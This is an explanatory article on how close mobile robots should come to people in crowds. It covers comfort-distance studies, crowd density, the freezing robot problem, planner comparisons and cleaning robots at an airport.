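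The last column shows why the average stopping distance is a poor setting for a robot. With its arms down, the robot would have to stop at 88 centimetres to suit 80% of participants, over 20 centimetres further away than the average. At 110 centimetres, about 36% of participants would have stopped a robot with its arms straight out, but only 8% would have stopped one with its arms down. A robot that needs to get close can therefore pull in its arms first.

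Room size had no detectable effect on where people stopped the robot, although 36 of the 41 participants felt more constrained by its closeness in the narrow room. Pupils were also wider in that room, which can be a sign of arousal or concentration, and comfort ratings were about 0.15 points lower on a seven-point scale. One of the five questions in the comfort score asked about feeling short of space, so a drop of less than a point on that question alone could explain the whole difference.

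Gao and colleagues point out that participants could respond only by pressing the button. In a real corridor, they might have stepped aside or turned away. The result still suggests that a narrow room can make people less at ease without changing the distance at which they act. A comfort model trained only on stopping distances would predict equal comfort in the two rooms.

### Few ratings come from dense places

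None of these hallway and stopping experiments shows how comfort distance changes with density, because most of them involved one pedestrian at a time. *Bi3* (2026) comes closer, combining 10.5 hours of movement data from 74 participants in the United States and France with their impressions of the robot. But only two participants at a time shared a small laboratory space with the robot, so they had close encounters but were not in a crowd. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues recorded real paths in a 59-square-metre room at Aston University with up to six people in it, or about 0.1 people per square metre, while a full train can be 40 times as dense.

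Collecting more recordings from full trains wouldn't fill the gap by itself. At four people per square metre, nobody is a metre and a half from the nearest stranger, so the data contain almost no ratings of long distances at high density. Virtual crowds like Haavisto's can avoid this problem because participants can still choose how far to stay from one figure.

Without such data, the model has to extrapolate, and the result depends on which formula the designer picks. Suppose ratings show a comfort distance of 1.10 metres at 0.1 people per square metre and 1.00 metre at one person per square metre. A straight line through these two points gives 0.67 metres at four people per square metre. A curve that falls by 10 centimetres for every tenfold increase in density also passes through both points, but gives 0.94 metres.

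New buildings raise the same difficulty. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues used only areas with sides of 6 to 10 metres, so their network was not trained on a station hall or a corridor 1.5 metres wide. A model meant to work in both wide and narrow spaces needs the distance to the walls on each side, because someone half a metre from the nearest wall may be at the edge of a ballroom or in the middle of a passage one metre wide. Measuring in four directions, as Melo and Moreno do, would distinguish these two places but could miss a pillar that stands diagonally from the person.

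When a comfort model has no relevant ratings, a robot can sometimes take a different route. In *Safe mobility support system using crowd mapping and avoidance route planning*, Saito, Tabata and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to check a robot's camera images for crowds every three metres. The robot's planner then chose a route around any crowd it detected. They note that whether a group counts as a crowd for a robot depends on the width of the passage as well as the number of people. The method is still crude, since the test crowd was eight students and the system often failed to recognise it from a distance.

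### Testing a model somewhere new

The usual test is to set aside some of the data at random, train the model on the rest and see how well it predicts what was set aside. This can make a comfort model look better than it is. Manso and colleagues shuffled their scores before dividing them, and many drawings had more than one score, so the same drawing could appear in both the training data and the test data. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues avoided this by keeping all versions of a path together, but their test still used the same raters and kinds of room as the training.

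A better test leaves out a whole setting. The researcher trains the model on every building except one, predicts people's ratings in that building, and repeats this for each building. The researcher can also leave out a range of densities, for example by training on places with fewer than one person per square metre and testing at two people per square metre. Leaving out some raters is useful too, because a model tested on the same raters it was trained on can do well by learning the habits of a few of them.

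Testing a model on a room left out of training requires a wider variety of rooms than most studies have. Gao and colleagues used two rooms, so holding one out would leave only one for training, and a model can't learn the effect of room width from a single width. For this test, ten buildings with 20 people in each would be more useful than one building with 200.

The test also has to use comfort ratings or interventions, since a model of observed spacing can predict positions well and still be wrong about comfort. A model that uses the same zone everywhere is a good baseline. If a model that adjusts for density and walls predicts ratings in the new building no better than this baseline, its adjustments probably describe only the buildings it was fitted to.

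## Should robots in dense crowds copy human spacing or keep comfort distances?

Suppose a comfort model passes such a test and correctly predicts that people on a packed platform would like a robot to stay 1.2 metres away. At two people per square metre, the passengers can't all be more than 76 centimetres from their nearest neighbour. A robot that copies their spacing therefore comes closer than people would like, but one that keeps 1.2 metres away may be unable to move.

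### The freezing robot problem

In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described what they called the *freezing robot problem*. Once a robot's surroundings become complicated enough, its planner (the program that chooses its path) rejects every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless manoeuvres. Trautman (2013) points out in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that there is usually a path the robot could have taken.

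One cause is uncertainty about where people are going. Suppose a planner allows half a metre for the bodies of the robot and the person, plus another half metre for every second it looks ahead. It must then avoid a circle around each person with a radius of 1.5 metres at two seconds and 2.5 metres at four. In a hall with one person per five square metres, placed at random, about 24% of the floor is still free at two seconds but only 2% at four. The planner then finds no route, even though the hall looks half empty.

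According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person is going, unless its planner also accounts for cooperation. People get through dense crowds because others turn a shoulder or slow down for them, as the students in Kleinmeier's experiment did, so a planner that assumes nobody will do this for a robot finds no gap to move through.

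*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) compared several robot path planners with a person steering the robot by remote control. Over about three months, a wheeled robot completed 488 six-metre runs through unscripted lunchtime crowds in a university cafeteria. At about one person per square metre, a planner designed on the assumption that people would cooperate did about as well as the human operator. A planner without this assumption behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and one that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

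An operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot in case of an emergency, which probably affected how customers behaved. The study also measured safety and efficiency rather than comfort, so it shows that a robot can get through a lunchtime crowd but not that the customers liked it.

Robots' performance in crowds declines well before they freeze. Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, cite an experiment in which performance became three times worse between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre. They attribute this to planners that assume people are as willing to share space where it is tight as they are in the open. In their simulated example, a robot and a pedestrian approach a door wide enough for both. One planner predicts that the pedestrian will leave no room, so the robot dodges needlessly. Another predicts that the pedestrian will slow down and then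 rush through, and plans an equally aggressive path for the robot. When the planner lets both become more accommodating near the door, they pass through together.

This is the best argument for copying people, although it supports copying how they adjust to each other more than copying a particular distance.

### How much room a clearance takes

A robot that keeps its distance from people also takes up space they could use. An empty circle with a radius of 1.2 metres covers about 4.5 square metres (π × 1.2²), which would hold nine people at a density of two per square metre.

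A circle of floor clear of people is also hard to find. For randomly placed people, Dixon's formula gives the share of the floor where a robot could stand with nobody inside its clearance distance, measured between body centres.

| People per square metre | People who would fit in a 1.2 m circle | Floor with nobody within 1.2 m | Floor with nobody within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 40% | 85% |
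| 0.5 | 2.3 | 10% | 68% |
| 1 | 4.5 | 1% | 46% |
| 2 | 9.0 | 0.01% | 21% |

Real people aren't scattered at random. Strangers who spread out leave fewer large gaps than the table suggests, while groups of friends leave more.

If the nine people move away and the whole crowd spreads out evenly, each person loses little space. On a platform of 40 square metres with 80 people, the circle around the robot leaves 35.5 square metres for everybody else, and the greatest distance they can all keep from each other falls from 76 to 72 centimetres. In practice, the people next to the robot would probably give up most of the space.

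A moving robot disturbs many more people than a stationary one. If it drives ten metres in a straight line through a stationary crowd with a clearance of 1.2 metres, the area it needs cleared along the way totals 28.5 square metres, and about 57 people have to step aside at some point. With a clearance of half a metre, about 22 people do.

### The case for keeping more distance

The strongest objection to copying human spacing is that people in a crowd often have no better option than to stand close, while a robot usually does. It can wait, slow down, take another route or come back in an hour. A commuter who lets a full train go gets home late, but waiting does no harm to a floor-cleaning robot, though it may inconvenience the owner.

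Passengers who stand close together also impose on each other about equally, and they all get a journey in return. A robot doesn't suffer from the closeness, and most of the people around it gain nothing from its trip. Even if it copies their spacing exactly, it makes an overcrowded place more crowded.

Contact with a robot can also be more dangerous than contact with a person. The PR2, a research robot, weighs 227 kilograms, about three times as much as a typical adult, so at the same speed it has about three times the kinetic energy. In a packed crowd, the person it bumps into may have no room to move away.

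Distance also gives the robot time to react. In *SNAP* (2026), a simulated robot's planner used a map covering only five metres by five, centred on the robot. The robot's success rate fell from 82% with 10 pedestrians to 73% with 16, but faster walkers caused more trouble than larger crowds, probably because they reached the robot sooner after appearing on its map. At an ordinary walking speed of 1.3 metres per second, someone walking straight towards a stationary robot would cover the 2.5 metres from the edge of the map in about two seconds.

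A robot that keeps a strict clearance freezes when it tries to cross a dense crowd, but perhaps it shouldn't be crossing one. Freezing is a stronger objection to keeping distance when the crowd forms around a robot that is already there, because a robot that stops in a doorway blocks people's way.

### Clearance in simulated crowds

Robots that are supposed to keep their distance often fail to. *EvoPlan* tested a simulated robot on the same five missions in a factory with 0 to 50 pedestrians. The robot's closest approach shrank as the factory filled up. It hit no one when there were 10 pedestrians, but collisions began above about 20 and reached about 2.5 per run at 50.

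The researchers say performance "degrades gracefully", partly because the robot spent less than 2% of its time within 45 centimetres of anyone, even in the largest crowd. That description fits the average moment fairly well, but not the robot's collisions with two or three people.

Even with 50 pedestrians, the factory wasn't dense. Each person had about 24 square metres, so they could all have stood more than five metres apart. The robot had difficulty because everyone was moving and it had to find a way past them. The closest approach is also the smallest distance in a whole run, so it tends to fall as the number of encounters rises, even if the typical encounter stays the same.

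The layout of a building can affect how close a robot comes to people more than the choice of planner does. In *Navigating the Crowd* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026), seven planners each completed 30 simulated runs in every scenario. In open space, the average closest distance to a person was between 1.52 and 1.73 metres, depending on the planner. On a map with corridors, small rooms and narrow passages, it was between 0.88 and 1.02 metres. The planner that kept the most distance in open space averaged only 0.99 metres on this map with the same settings. Someone who compared two robots in different buildings could easily misjudge which one tends to give people more room.

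Some of these simulations also make cooperation impossible. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the pedestrians did not avoid the robot. The best method reached its goal in about 95% of runs with 5 pedestrians and 82% with 15. It sometimes failed because several people together closed off every escape route, although the robot could have avoided any one of them. Real pedestrians would usually move, so the simulation may underestimate how often a robot gets through, but it does show how often the robot depends on people to step aside.

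### Intruding on people or diverting them

Time spent close to people is an incomplete measure of how considerate a robot is, because people can move away from it. In *SICNav-Diffusion*, Samavi, Lem and colleagues (2025) ran 240 trials in which a robot and one to three people had to cross a five-by-nine-metre room on routes that met in the middle. The robot always used the same controller, with one of four methods of predicting where people would go.

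With two or three people in the room, the robot spent the least time within 45 centimetres of anyone when it used the simplest method, which assumed that everyone would keep walking as they were. A score based only on closeness would therefore have ranked this method first, but it also pushed people furthest from their shortest paths. In one trial, the robot turned towards a man who had already stepped aside, forcing him to step further. Samavi and colleagues conclude that people were running away from the robot.

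Keeping robots farther from people may not always divert people more. In the trial, the simplest method was also the worst at predicting people's movements, and better predictions can reduce both close passes and detours. With the researchers' own method, the robot spent less time close to people than with the two other learned methods, without diverting people more. The researchers did not ask anyone whether a detour was worse than a close pass.

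People may also refuse to help avoid a collision. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026), 80 people in Michigan and Toulouse built block towers, two at a time, in a 3.5-metre square while a robot drove among them. The researchers scored how much each party moved to prevent a collision. A negative score means someone's movement made a collision more likely.

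| Site | Robot's weight | Robot's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 24.5 kg | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Toulouse | 227 kg | 0.18 | 0.02 |

At both sites, the robot did more than people to avoid collisions. A planner that assumed people would do half the avoiding would have been wrong in this room. People may have cooperated more in Toulouse because the robot there was much larger, but the sites also differed in other ways.

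Stratton and colleagues also found that people walked faster when the robot took longer paths. In Toulouse, discomfort was higher when the robot drove faster and more directly. These are correlations from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that the robot's efficiency and people's convenience often conflict in a small space.

### How people rate close passes in tight places

In *RESONATE* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026), people rated a real robot as it passed them. The researchers tested eight controllers five times in each of eight scenes, for 320 runs. Thirty volunteers took turns walking around the robot, which drove at up to 0.6 metres per second in an area of four by five metres. They scored the robot from 1 to 5 for safety, friendliness, naturalness and foresight, without knowing which controller was in use.

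Two scenes were especially tight. In the narrow turn, the robot had to enter a passage as someone came out of it, then reach a goal near a second person. In the mixed scene, it had to cross a room with one person standing and two walking. DWA and MPPI are two common methods of choosing a robot's next movement. Some versions add a penalty based on a map around people or on *social forces*, a standard model of how pedestrians change each other's paths. The social force model can also steer the robot directly, as can ORCA.

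| Controller | Narrow turn: closest gap | Runs completed | Rating | Mixed scene: closest gap | Runs completed | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWA | 0.36 m | 5 of 5 | 2.70 | 0.25 m | 5 of 5 | 2.30 |
| DWA with map | 0.50 m | 5 of 5 | 3.05 | 0.23 m | 5 of 5 | 2.27 |
| DWA with social forces | 0.83 m | 1 of 5 | 2.38 | 0.53 m | 5 of 5 | 3.70 |
| MPPI | 0.50 m | 3 of 5 | 3.85 | 0.27 m | 3 of 5 | 2.83 |
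| MPPI with map | 0.47 m | 3 of 5 | 3.33 | 0.45 m | 4 of 5 | 3.54 |
| MPPI with social forces | 0.52 m | 5 of 5 | 3.80 | 0.32 m | 4 of 5 | 2.78 |
| ORCA | 0.60 m | 1 of 5 | 2.44 | 0.69 m | 5 of 5 | 2.83 |
| Social forces alone | 0.45 m | 4 of 5 | 3.45 | 0.78 m | 2 of 5 | 2.04 |

The gaps are average distances from the edge of the robot to the edge of the person. In the narrow turn, the two controllers that kept the most distance got the lowest ratings, and each failed four runs out of five. But the controller that came closest was also unpopular. The best-rated controllers left about half a metre in both scenes. These results support keeping a moderate distance more than they support coming as close as possible.

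People seem to have found the controller that left 0.83 metres in the narrow turn awkward rather than dangerous. It usually failed by stopping at the corner just as the pedestrian appeared. People rated it 3.62 for safety, higher than several controllers that finished more often, but only 1.00 for naturalness.

Each combination was run only five times, so the differences in rating could be due to chance. The volunteers were 27 years old on average, three quarters of them were men, and most had some experience of robots. There were never more than three people in the room, so these were tight encounters rather than dense crowds. The controllers also differed in speed, smoothness and how often they stopped, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people liked the half-metre distance itself.

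### Cleaning robots at an airport

In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed two models of cleaning robot for six hours at a large European airport that gets crowded. They picked out 40 incidents and analysed 22 short clips moment by moment. They chose clips that showed particular problems clearly, so we can't tell from the study how often those problems occur.

One robot was sweeping in front of an empty gate when a plane began to unload. Passengers came out, and the robot got stuck behind a luggage trolley, where everyone had to walk around it. A supervisor eventually drove it away. The crowd had formed around the robot, so a rule against entering crowds would not have helped unless it also accounted for when planes arrive.

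Stopping also caused trouble elsewhere. A robot halted in front of a couple and a mother with her child, and after a few seconds they started to walk around it. Then it moved again into the path of the mother, who had to pull the child along to get past. A person who stops like this is usually letting others go first, but the robot was not. A larger distance would help here only if people could also tell what the robot was about to do.

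Some of the worst positions had little to do with distance. One robot drove toward the gap between the first and second people in a café queue, and they moved apart to let it through, but it stopped, turned its wheel from side to side and then went around them. Another robot passed between travellers and their bags, then stopped in front of a toilet door. A robot that copied the average distance between people could make all of these mistakes, because two people in a queue may stand far enough apart for a robot to fit between them.

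The robots mostly avoided collisions, and the delays were short. The cleaners thought the robots saved time, although staff had to supervise them and take control when one got too close to people. Brown and colleagues argue that this isn't good enough, because small annoyances add up and would grow if robots became common.

### Between copying and keeping away

The airport staff had already found one compromise by running the robots at night when they could. This is probably better than any spacing formula for work that can wait, but urgent deliveries need other options.

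A robot can use different distances for passing and for waiting, because being half a metre from someone for two seconds imposes less on them than staying there for ten minutes. It can also wait against a wall, where its clearance takes up a little over half as much floor as in the middle of a hall, or in a corner, where it takes up a little over a quarter.

Robots could also be allowed to keep a shorter distance when more people are nearby. *EvoPlan* used a program to extract such a rule from recordings of people driving a robot along pavements by remote control. The robot must always stay at least 48 centimetres from anything, and at least 60 when fewer than three people are nearby. The fixed minimum is useful because it stops the distance from shrinking to zero. But the limit may be lower around three or more people only because the drivers were short of room.

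A robot can also ask for cooperation openly. Trautman and colleagues first used a low robot with a camera and a laptop on top, which customers hardly noticed above 0.3 people per square metre. People responded well after the researchers built it up to roughly the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat and a tablet for a face. Being visible makes it easier for people to step aside, but they may not be happy to do so.

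On most errands, a robot should avoid the crowd if possible, keep the comfort distance where there is room, and pass closer, slowly and briefly, only when waiting would be worse. Waiting can be worse for the crowd as well as for the robot's owner, as it was at the airport gate.

### Whose comfort counts?

Researchers can measure how long a robot spends close to people, how far they walk to avoid it, how late it arrives and how they rate it. None of these measurements shows how much one person's discomfort should count against another's delay.

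Suppose a robot can either drive straight through a group or curve around it. The straight route puts the robot within 45 centimetres of six people for two seconds each, a total of 12 seconds of intrusion. The curved route makes three other people each walk two metres further, which adds about 4.6 seconds of walking in total. The curve is better if a second of intrusion is worse than about 0.4 seconds of extra walking. Crowding multipliers suggest that researchers could estimate how one person trades space against time, but here the people who gain space are not the ones who lose time.

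How close a robot should come to people also depends on its purpose. Many people would accept a close pass from a robot carrying medicine to a ward but not from one mopping the floor. The argument that a robot loses nothing by waiting doesn't apply to an autonomous wheelchair, because its passenger has as much right as anyone else to squeeze onto a full train.

A robot that keeps the average preferred distance also comes too close for many people, as Gao's stopping distances showed. Bystanders at an airport have even less say than volunteers, since they never agreed to share the floor with a robot and can't easily go elsewhere. The company that runs the robot gains when it saves time, so the company has a reason to give their discomfort too little weight.
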